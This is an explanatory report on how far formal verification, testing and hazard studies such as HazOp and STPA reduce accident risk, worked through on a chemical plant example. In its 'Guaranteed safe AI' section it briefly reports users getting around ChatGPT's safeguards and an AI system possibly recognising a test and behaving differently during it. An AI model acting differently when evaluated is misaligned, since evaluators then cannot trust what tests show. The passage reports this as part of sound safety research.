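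As with a hand-drawn tree, the result leaves out any fault that nobody has listed, such as the wrong material in tank A.

Formal models can also reveal hazardous sequences of human actions. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) modelled a workstation where a robot stops if a laser scanner detects a person nearby. The worker can override this stop to inspect the robot's work up close. The team extracted from the model 22 sequences of human actions, each at most ten events long, that could put the worker beside a moving robot. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, goes to fetch a part and returns to place it while the robot is running. The model left out how long each event takes, so the team replayed the sequences in a detailed simulation to find out how dangerous they were.

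### Calculating the likelihood

Once xSAP has a fault tree, it can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the faults. It treats faults as independent unless the user defines a common cause, such as crystals of A that block both sensors. It can also express this probability as a formula, so analysts can vary the inputs without repeating the search.

To use a probabilistic model checker, engineers attach a probability or a rate to each change of state in a model, and the tool calculates the chance that a property will fail within a given time. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies this method to fault trees in which the order of events matters.

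The order of failures matters slightly in the example plant. The sensor develops a hidden fault 0.02 times a year, staff test it once a year, and the flow of A stops 0.3 times a year. The static calculation gives 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 explosions a year from this cause. A model checker would calculate the chance that the sensor fails first and the flow then stops before the next test, which is about 0.0027. The static figure is higher because it counts further losses of flow after the reactor has exploded. A 10% difference hardly justifies a new tool, but the difference can be much larger in systems where spare parts take over in sequence or staff make repairs during operation.

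### What the standards give credit for

IEC 61508 recommends formal methods more strongly as the integrity level rises, and IEC 61511 recommends them for specifying requirements. In aviation, DO-333 supplements DO-178C by explaining how to use formal methods at each stage of software development. It lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, but they must still test the program on the hardware that will run it.

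A proof, like other careful development methods, does not by itself supply a failure probability. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one way to connect a proof to such a probability. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. If they were already 95% confident that it contained no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. A proof can help justify that earlier confidence, but engineers still have to judge how much confidence the proof deserves.

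### Engineers' doubts and the cost of a proof

Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers at the German engineering company Bosch, all with some knowledge of formal methods, for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). In the survey, 71% thought formal verification would definitely or very probably make systems safer, and 83% thought it at least probably usable in real development. But 44% found formal notation hard to understand, while 34% found it easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves experts, more found it hard than easy. One safety engineer said of temporal logic formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean."

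Counterexamples were another obstacle because a model checker prints them as long lists of variables. Kaleeswaran and colleagues developed a tool that marks the faulty step and explains it in near-English. Thirteen engineers tried to understand a fault in an airbag system from the raw output, then one in a power steering system with the explanation. Most found the explanation easier and quicker. Because the study had no control group and the researchers were testing their own tool, the result is weak evidence of how much time the tool would save.

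The Bosch survey also suggests that formalisation takes most of the time in verification. One expert recalled a project in which formalising the model and the requirements took a couple of hours, but running the model checker took only seconds. An AI system that writes proofs would therefore save very little time on a controller like the example trip, where the proof is already automatic. It could save much more in theorem proving, where specialists otherwise have to find the invariants themselves. Engineers would not need to trust the AI system for this, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow.

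There is no such check on the translation of a requirement into logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that a language model translated aerospace requirements into temporal logic with 88.4% semantic accuracy. If errors are independent, a model with that accuracy would translate all ten requirements in a set correctly only about 29% of the time. A mistranslation can also make a faulty program pass. If the translation left the G out of the trip's formula, the tool would check only the first moment of operation and could report success for a program that failed an hour later. JK, who is responsible for H1 in the hazard log, should compare each formula with the HazOp action it came from before anyone relies on the proof.

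## Which risks remain after a system has been formally verified?

Suppose engineers have proved that the example plant's program sends pump B a stop command within two seconds whenever the measured flow of A is at or below the set limit. The reactor could still explode, because the proof covers only the program and relies on a property and assumptions that people chose.

| What the proof leaves open | Example in the plant | How engineers might find it |
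|---|---|---|
| A hazard nobody listed | A and B do not mix, so part of the reactor holds too much B although the total amounts are right | Return to the HazOp, accident records and operators |
| A property that misstates the hazard | The property requires a trip only after several low readings in a row, so a flow that keeps cutting out never triggers one | Compare the property with the worksheet; simulate the whole plant |
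| A false environment assumption | Tank A contains the wrong liquid, so a normal flow reading does not mean that A is arriving | Analyse deliveries; inspect and calibrate sensors |
| Hardware failure | The contactor sticks and pump B ignores the order to stop | Test the trip regularly; fit duplicate parts |
| An error in a tool or compiler | The compiler turns the proved program into machine code that behaves differently | Test the program on the real controller |
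| A change after the proof | The owners fit a larger impeller to pump B, and two seconds is now too slow | Reopen the hazard log entry after every modification |

A misstated property can be hard to notice because every component may meet its requirements. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks. The one rated healthier sent the commands, but it had a fault that stopped them from reaching the pumps. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea in the requirements of what counted as healthy. A proof that each computer met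 those requirements would not have revealed that mistake.

### How much risk does a proof remove?

In the plant's single-sensor design, the trip's logic fails on one demand in 1,000. Suppose the logic is a program, program errors account for that whole figure, and a proof removes them all. The explosion frequency changes as follows:

- Before the proof: 0.3 × (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.005) = 0.0048 a year
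- After the proof: 0.3 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.0045 a year

The plant would explode about once in 222 years instead of once in 208. The owners would gain far more from a better sensor.

The gain is much larger when software dominates the risk. Take the improved design, with two sensors and two contactors that staff test every month. Together, the sensors and contactors fail on about 0.000126 of demands. If both sets of logic run the same program, it still adds 0.001:

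- Before the proof: 0.3 × (0.000126 + 0.001) = 0.00034 a year
- After the proof: 0.3 × 0.000126 = 0.000038 a year

Here the proof makes an explosion about nine times less frequent, and the plant needs that reduction to meet its target of once in 10,000 years.

Verification can also be worth a lot when a program is worse than anyone assumed, as with the faulty start-up override.

### Bugs in verified systems

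In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers keep their copies consistent by following a set of rules, called a protocol, that is notoriously difficult to program correctly.

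The team read the code and specifications, looking for assumptions that might be false. They then tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and made the operating system return errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching.

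| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
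| Protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The proof did not cover memory use, and the program ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

The specification and tool bugs could have let a faulty program pass verification, although they did not make the existing servers give wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this by changing seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against duplicate requests. The program still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the required property differently. A user who understood the property as Fonseca and colleagues did would have relied on a guarantee that the proof did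 not provide.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that verification works on the part it covers. The team found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. But they also give a plausible reason for the difference, which is that a programming mistake in a verified part survives only if the developers also make a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

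Three prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the team missed, but the results still give engineers a good idea of where to test. The faulty interfaces were usually only a few hundred lines of code, and the team's testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In the example plant, engineers should concentrate on testing the code that converts the meters' signals into litres a minute and the code that sends the order to the contactor. CERN's stand-in for the secret Siemens function was at a similar boundary.

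Compilers need testing too. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testing can catch some of what a proof leaves out, because it exercises the real program, compiler and hardware together. The difficulty is the number of tests. If a system fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is no higher than p, engineers need enough failure-free demands to bring that chance down to 5%:

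n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 per demand, the single-sensor trip's logic | 3,000 demands |
| 0.00033 per demand, the plant's requirement for the whole trip | 9,000 demands |
| One failure in a billion hours, the aviation target | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

These numbers are six times higher than the earlier 1,500 demands and 57,000 years, which only brought the average estimate down to the target.

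Testing the trip's program on 9,000 realistic demands is feasible. If each simulated loss of flow takes a minute, the tests will take about six days. Testing to the aviation target is not feasible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that engineers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

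Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how much more reliable a program becomes as developers remove each bug, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to get a very small probability of joint failure. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers also cannot confirm independence by testing when failures must be extremely rare. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a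 century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how quickly the returns from debugging diminish. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. That is less than a fourfold improvement, and it took almost 12 times as much total testing. The most frequent faults appear early, leaving the rare ones. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available at the time could validate ultra-high dependability in complex software.

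They did not think the targets themselves were unreasonable. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

### The chance that a program is perfect

A proof can contribute to a numerical estimate if engineers treat it as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system's main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is fault-free, so assessors required it to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired channel can also shut down the reactor.

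Let f be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. "Perfect" means that the channel will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. The derivation has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
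2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main one does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(main channel fails and simple channel is imperfect).
3. This equals P(simple channel is imperfect) × P(main channel fails, given that the simple one is imperfect).
4. If engineers already know f, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere tells them nothing about whether the main channel will fail on this particular demand. The last probability is therefore just f.

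P(system fails) ≤ f × q

Engineers cannot multiply two ordinary failure probabilities in this way, because some demands are harder than others. If one channel has failed, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Imperfection avoids this problem because it is a property of the whole program and does not vary between demands.

The result assumes that either channel can stop the plant on its own and that the two share almost no machinery. It also excludes random hardware failures, which analysts must add separately. A second channel also adds unneeded shutdowns, because either one can stop the plant when nothing is wrong.

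In practice nobody knows f or q exactly, and doubts about one may spread to the other. If the main channel fails a test because its developers misunderstood the plant, the developers of the simple channel may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability s that both channels share a fault, and assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ s + (1 − s) × f × q

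With s = 0.00001, f = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Reducing f and q to 0.0001 each would lower their product to one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of s.

The example plant could use its program as the main channel and a simple flow switch with its own contactor as the other. With the same values of f and q, the product is 0.00001. But if crystals of A block every flow device on one demand in 2,000, s is 0.0005, which is 50 times larger.

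A valid proof does not make q zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for well-analysed software, but admit that people have no experience of assessing such probabilities. The formula is sound under its assumptions, but engineers must choose q and s largely by judgement, and the result often depends mainly on s.

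### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend formal guarantees from programs to the effects that advanced AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining an AI system with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
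- A verifier produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. For the example plant, the world model would cover the pipes, pumps and reactor, and the specification would require more A than B at all times.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a deeper theory of structures. The comparison supports the need for better theory more than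 the need for formal proof, since engineers made bridges safer with approximate models and generous safety margins.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that any guarantee would apply to a simplified model and not to the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain errors but had no proof that the craft would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

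*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which quotes Dickson at length, accepts that no model is exact but argues that it need not be. A model can be deliberately cautious, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a guarantee based on it holds as long as the real temperature does. Limits on the starting conditions may also be enough, which partly answers Dickson's objection that nobody could measure them in enough detail. If the world departs from the model, a monitor can detect this and switch to a simpler backup controller.

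The plant's engineers used the same approach when they added 4 litres a minute to the trip's limit to allow for meter errors. It works well for quantities that somebody has thought to include. No margin on the flow readings would protect the reactor if A and B failed to mix, and a monitor would detect the problem only if it measured something that poor mixing changed.

The two sides disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson does not expect anyone to build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting how a new virus affects people would require a simulation of the whole body. The reply proposes a narrower check of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would be much easier, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Even a perfect check for cell entry would not cover every danger, since DNA can also carry the instructions for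 a toxin.

Dickson also doubts that AI will make the approach practical in time. Dickson grants that AI can help with proofs, but expects models and specifications to remain the bottleneck. The reply cites rapid gains in automated proof and predicts that AI assistants will help people write models and find gaps in specifications. AI systems have since become far better at proofs, which supports a point Dickson had already conceded. This progress does not settle whether they can produce trustworthy models of complicated physical systems.

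Another objection is that people could not tell whether the machine in front of them matched the one in the proof. The proposed solution is to use cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that nobody had swapped the program. Somebody would still have to inspect the sensors.

The reply claims less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. It does not promise complete safety, and it describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. That is a reasonable case for research, but it offers no guarantee against many of the dangers Dickson had in mind.

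Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". They would rather place little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can verify by established methods, much as Sizewell B backs up its complex channel with a simple one. They acknowledge that this is harder when the simpler systems also need AI to perceive their surroundings, as in a self-driving car.

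## How many hazards do these studies miss?

Engineers can write a proof or calculate a frequency only for a hazard that somebody has identified, so both leave out any hazard that the earlier studies missed. The number of missed hazards is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list. Suokas (1988) observed in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics often called safety analyses incomplete, although researchers had done little to test them.

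Analysts can test whether a study is complete by its own rules, such as applying every guide word to every element, but a study that passes can still miss hazards. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, argues that any decent method comes with such a test of relative completeness, and finds it odd that people call completeness impossible.

To estimate what is missing, researchers have used three approaches:

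- They give one system to independent teams and compare the lists.
- They apply several methods to one system and treat everything that any method found as the full list.
- They take accidents that have happened and check whether a study found the causes, or would have found them.

All three usually count hazards without weighting them. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) also defines completeness as the share of the expected loss that an analysis finds. The two definitions can give very different results. A team that found only H2 and H3 in the example plant would have found two of the three hazards but missed the main cause of explosions, H1, the state in which B reaches or exceeds A.

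### Two contractors and one requirement

The British defence project that Caseley and colleagues studied came close to a controlled experiment. The two contractors competing to equip a military vehicle worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HazOp, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three early safety tasks and the other spent 350.

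An independent safety auditor matched the two hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor matched them again at the end without seeing the first one's results. Caseley and colleagues then estimated the total number of hazards by capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some animals, tags them and releases them. If half the animals in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population.

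Here the first contractor's hazards are the tagged animals and the second contractor's are the second catch. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers that each contractor found, N₁₂ is the number they both found, and N is the unknown total. If the contractors searched independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, then:

N₁₂ ÷ N₂ ≈ N₁ ÷ N, so N ≈ N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

At the end of the phase this gives 40 × 41 ÷ 35, or about 47 hazards.

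| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 68 | 47 |
| Estimated share found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated share found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

The midpoint figures leave out some optional enhancements that the customer later dropped. With those included, the estimated total was 84 and each contractor had found only about half.

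Some of the missed hazards were ordinary ones. Only the first contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the second listed inadequate ventilation.

The improvement between the two comparisons is probably smaller than it looks. The estimated total number of hazards fell by about 20, which better searching cannot explain. The contractors may have merged or deleted entries or changed their designs, and the second auditor may have accepted looser matches.

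The contractors rated 12 of the shared hazards differently for severity. Seven of these ratings differed by one category, three by two, and two by three, which is the difference between Negligible and Catastrophic.

### Why easy hazards distort the estimate

Capture-recapture gives misleading totals when some hazards are much easier to find than others. Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of them among the 30. The formula gives a total of 30, so the first team appears to have found everything. But the second team may have searched quickly and found only obvious hazards, in which case the overlap is very weak evidence about the obscure ones.

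The error can be large even when both teams work hard. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. Each team has a 95% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team will find 52.5 hazards, and about 45.6 will be on both lists:

52.5 × 52.5 ÷ 45.6 ≈ 60

Each team would seem to have found 87% of the hazards, close to the two defence contractors' figures of 85% and 88%, but would really have found 53%. Teams that share a method, a checklist or a drawing are likely to miss the same hazards, so the contractors' figures are probably too high. Differences between their designs partly offset this by lowering the figures, since a hazard in only one design can never match one found in the other.

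The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HazOps, reports similar agreement from trials at several sites, where two equally expert teams studied the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The result for major accidents is encouraging, but both teams in each trial used the same method, and the company doesn't say how many scenarios the percentages are based on.

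### Suokas's three measures

In the 1985 dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas tested HazOp by comparing parallel analyses of the same object, then checking the results against other methods and against records of real accidents. Caseley and colleagues give the formulas and the results.

| Measure | What it divides | Result for HazOp |
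|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found, by hazards all the teams found | 100% in only one of three experiments |
| Coverage | Hazards the method found, by all known hazards of the kinds it is meant to find | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method also found, by all hazards in those reports | 71% |

When Suokas also counted deviations and the lasting conditions that make accidents more likely, reliability fell to as low as 50%. Teams could therefore agree on a hazard but disagree about its possible causes, which is a problem for a designer who has to block each cause.

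The coverage figure overstates the share of hazards that HazOp finds because it excludes those the method does not look for. Validity is more relevant to a plant's owner, and it implies that HazOp missed about three in ten of the hazards that had appeared in accidents.

In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search itself, which relies on prompts and judgement and has no fixed procedure to lead every team to the same answer.

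Suokas and Pyy (1988) later extended the accident test to more methods in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from a databank. They then judged which contributing factors analysts would have identified by applying four methods to the whole plant: HazOp, FMEA, action error analysis, which examines mistakes in operating procedures, and a method that examines management.

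| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the process state were the hardest to identify. The figures cover all four methods, so they do not measure how well HazOp would have done alone.

Hindsight may have raised these figures, because Suokas and Pyy judged what a team would have found. Someone who knows that a mechanic left a valve shut can easily believe that a team would have thought of it. But accident records can also make a method look worse than it is. If a study finds a hazard and engineers remove it, that hazard causes no accident, so missed hazards cause a disproportionate share of the accidents that do happen.

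### A distillation plant in Denmark

Taylor and colleagues followed one plant from its first drawings to its commissioning in November 1980. The plant, owned by the Danish company Grindsted Products, distilled methanol from another product in batches. The team applied one method after another and counted what each added.

| Analysis | Time in meetings | Hazards found so far, as a share of those visible on the drawings |
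|---|---|---|
| HazOp | 15 person-hours | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 person-hours | 99% |
| Checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident reports | 1.5 person-hours | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 person-hours | 100% |

The last row is 100% because Taylor and colleagues assumed that they had found every hazard by then. They had found about 200 significant hazards. Commissioning revealed about 20 more that nobody could have seen on a drawing, which reduced the share found beforehand to about 90%. Years of operation might have revealed others.

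HazOp did badly mainly because the team had no operating procedures to work from. A batch plant has a different normal state at each step, so a valve that should be open during filling may be dangerous if it stays open during distillation. The HazOp team missed many hazards of this kind. In action error analysis, the team went through the 15 steps of the procedure and asked what would happen if an operator skipped a step, did it too early or did it to the wrong valve. Action error analysis also led to more design changes than HazOp, 23 compared with 12.

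The worksheet also affected how many hazards the team found. The same group had earlier studied a version of the plant that nobody built. For the equipment that the two versions had in common, the first HazOp recorded 9 possible disturbances and led to 2 changes. The second, with common causes printed on the worksheet, recorded 19 and led to 12. The printed causes may not explain the whole increase, because the team had already practised on similar equipment. Taylor and colleagues thought the printed causes were most useful late in a long session, when people were tired.

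One serious hazard remained in the finished plant even though the team had found it. A single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had recorded the general problem, but the action sheet was ambiguous and partial fixes made it look solved. Somebody noticed the remaining hazard during the last days of testing. A count of identified hazards would have included this one, even though the plant was still unsafe.

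About 90% of the hazards the team identified still appeared significant after construction, so looking for more hazards produced few false alarms.

### What accident investigators found in old studies

Investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board offer another view of what hazard studies miss. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, present a fault tree of the HazOp process itself, with 17 ways in which a study can go wrong. Twelve of them have documented examples from the Board's cases, including these:

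| Problem with the hazard study | Accident |
|---|---|
| It did not cover start-up and shutdown | BP Texas City; BP Amoco |
| It left out important guide words for batch processes | Formosa Plastics |
| Analysts failed to identify a corrosion mechanism | Chevron's Richmond refinery |
| Analysts did not understand the chemical reactions well enough | T2 Laboratories; BP Amoco |
| The drawing omitted an emergency power supply | A release of oleum, a form of sulphuric acid |
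| Analysts relied on alarms that did not work | BP Texas City |
| Analysts ignored earlier incidents or the resulting recommendations | BP Texas City; BP Amoco; Formosa Plastics; Chevron |

These cases help in deciding what to check in a new study, but they do not show how often studies miss hazards. The Board investigates plants that have had accidents, and nobody has counted how many similar studies found the hazard in time.

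### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, the system safety specialist who objected to software failure probabilities, says even careful studies can miss hazards. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that HazOp, fault trees and standard PRA rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Engineers designed these methods 50 to 70 years ago, when they could explain most accidents as a chain of component failures, or of deviations that led to failures. They could prevent such accidents by making parts more reliable and putting barriers between failures.

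According to Leveson, computers, more tightly connected designs and new roles for operators have since added other causes of accidents, including mistakes in software requirements and operator confusion. Operators who once adjusted valves by hand now supervise automation, and may do the wrong thing because they misunderstand what it is doing. A combination of components can also cause an accident even when each one works as designed.

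Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. High liquid levels then triggered a protection system that closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded, even though no safety device had failed.

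The example supports part of the argument, since the protection system caused harm by working. But HazOp teams look for deviations as well as failures, as Leveson acknowledges, and high pressure is a standard one. The cause would have been harder for them to find. Everyone at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, because tests had shown this for an earlier version of the catalyst and nobody repeated them when the composition changed. Analysts using a newer method would have started with the same false belief.

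In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion about the older methods, calling hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and arguing that only an approach that covers the whole system can be complete.

### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for orders that would put the system in a dangerous state, whether or not anything has failed. For the example plant, the four steps would go roughly like this:

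1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is a death or a destroyed reactor, and the hazard is H1.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders and what information comes back. The operator and the trip program both control pump B, and the flow meters report to the program. The diagram can also include the managers who write the procedures and the regulators who inspect the plant.
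3. Identify unsafe control actions. The order to stop pump B is unsafe if the program leaves it out when A is low, gives it too late or withdraws it too soon. The order to start pump B is unsafe if the reactor is short of A.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The flow meter might be upstream of a leak, so that the program receives a normal reading. An operator might restart pump B in the belief that the trip will step in, without knowing that a start-up override has disabled it.

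A team could get much of step 3 of STPA from HazOp. Applying NO, LATE and REVERSE to the controller's state diagram produced almost the same three faults in the stop command. Step 4 differs more from HazOp, because analysts have to ask why a working program or a sensible person would give the wrong command. STPA also needs less design detail at the start, so engineers can use it to write requirements before anyone has drawn the piping layout.

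### HazOp and STPA on a fertiliser plant

Engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry, but Leveson says very few scientific studies compare it with HazOp. Many of the published comparisons set experienced HazOp teams against STPA beginners, often on very simple systems.

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the best comparison so far. It concerned the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, a large, experienced team had carried out a HazOp and recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers had checked the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not shut a seal gas valve when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The HazOp had not identified the need to shut the valve in that situation.

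A second team, whose members also had over a decade of experience with their method, then applied STPA to the same system. They used only information from before the plant opened and, according to Leveson, knew nothing about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HazOp team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, but it identified the causes of the fire and the necessary corrections. Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. The researchers concluded that only STPA dealt adequately with problems such as missing logic in the automation, conflicting orders from different controllers and operators' false assumptions.

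The result is impressive for a small team, but the comparison favours STPA. The researchers scored the methods mainly against an incident that the HazOp had already missed, so HazOp could not outperform STPA on that test. Leveson does not report how many hazards HazOp found and STPA missed. She also developed STPA and has an interest in its success. In a fairer test, both teams would analyse several plants before any accident. The researchers would then count the hazards that each team alone had found and wait to see which ones mattered.

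### Is the method to blame, or the way people use it?

Defenders of HazOp answer that most misses come from poor studies. The Process Improvement Institute says that an expert team with accurate documents will find nearly all major accident scenarios if it also reviews start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. It estimates that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, but says over 80% of the thousands of HazOps it has audited did not cover those periods properly.

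Much of the evidence supports this. Taylor and colleagues found most of their missing hazards as soon as they examined the operating procedure. The Texas City study did not cover start-up, and the Moerdijk explosion happened during one. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten operating companies by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, found that the companies handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance inconsistently, and in some cases inadequately. Even the fertiliser plant's missing valve action mattered only when a unit tripped, so a defender could say that a better study of shutdowns would have found it.

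Team quality matters too. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared worksheets from 16 studies of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with the plant drawings. The share of existing safeguards that a team listed varied significantly with its leader's experience and with how consistently it applied the method. Missing a safeguard is less serious than missing a hazard, but it suggests the team did not read the drawing carefully.

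The defence does not explain all the missed hazards. Suokas and Pyy assumed that analysts would apply all four methods to the whole plant, including one designed for operating procedures, and still expected the analysts to miss 45% of the contributing factors. Management problems were the hardest to find, and even a better HazOp leader would be applying guide words to pipes and procedures, not to budgets or staffing. The fertiliser plant's HazOp also met most of the conditions that defenders set.

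The defence also has a logical problem, because after an accident investigators can nearly always find something that the team should have done differently. Wu and Lind's list of 17 possible sources of error includes "inherent limitation of the method", but gives no documented example of it. That may mean that such limits rarely matter, or that investigators classify every miss as somebody's mistake. If more than 80% of studies fall short of the defenders' conditions, a plant's owner should expect the results of an ordinary HazOp, not an ideal one.

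For most owners, the improvement that takes the least work is to examine the operating procedures as well as the drawings. Taylor and colleagues needed about three person-hours for each step of a procedure, so a ten-step start-up procedure would take about 30. The example plant's hazard log still lists start-up and shutdown as unexamined, and start-up is when the faulty override would let pump B run without any A. STPA would be a sensible addition if the owners later let software control both pumps, because more of the danger would then come from commands the software gives while everything is working.

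## How accurate are calculated accident frequencies?

Even when a study finds the right hazards, its analysts may get the frequencies wrong. Engineers can check the frequencies by comparing them with what later happens, or by asking several teams to analyse the same plant and seeing whether their answers agree. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because teams that use the same failure data can all be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because if two teams' frequencies for the same burst pipe differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

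### Two exercises on ammonia stores

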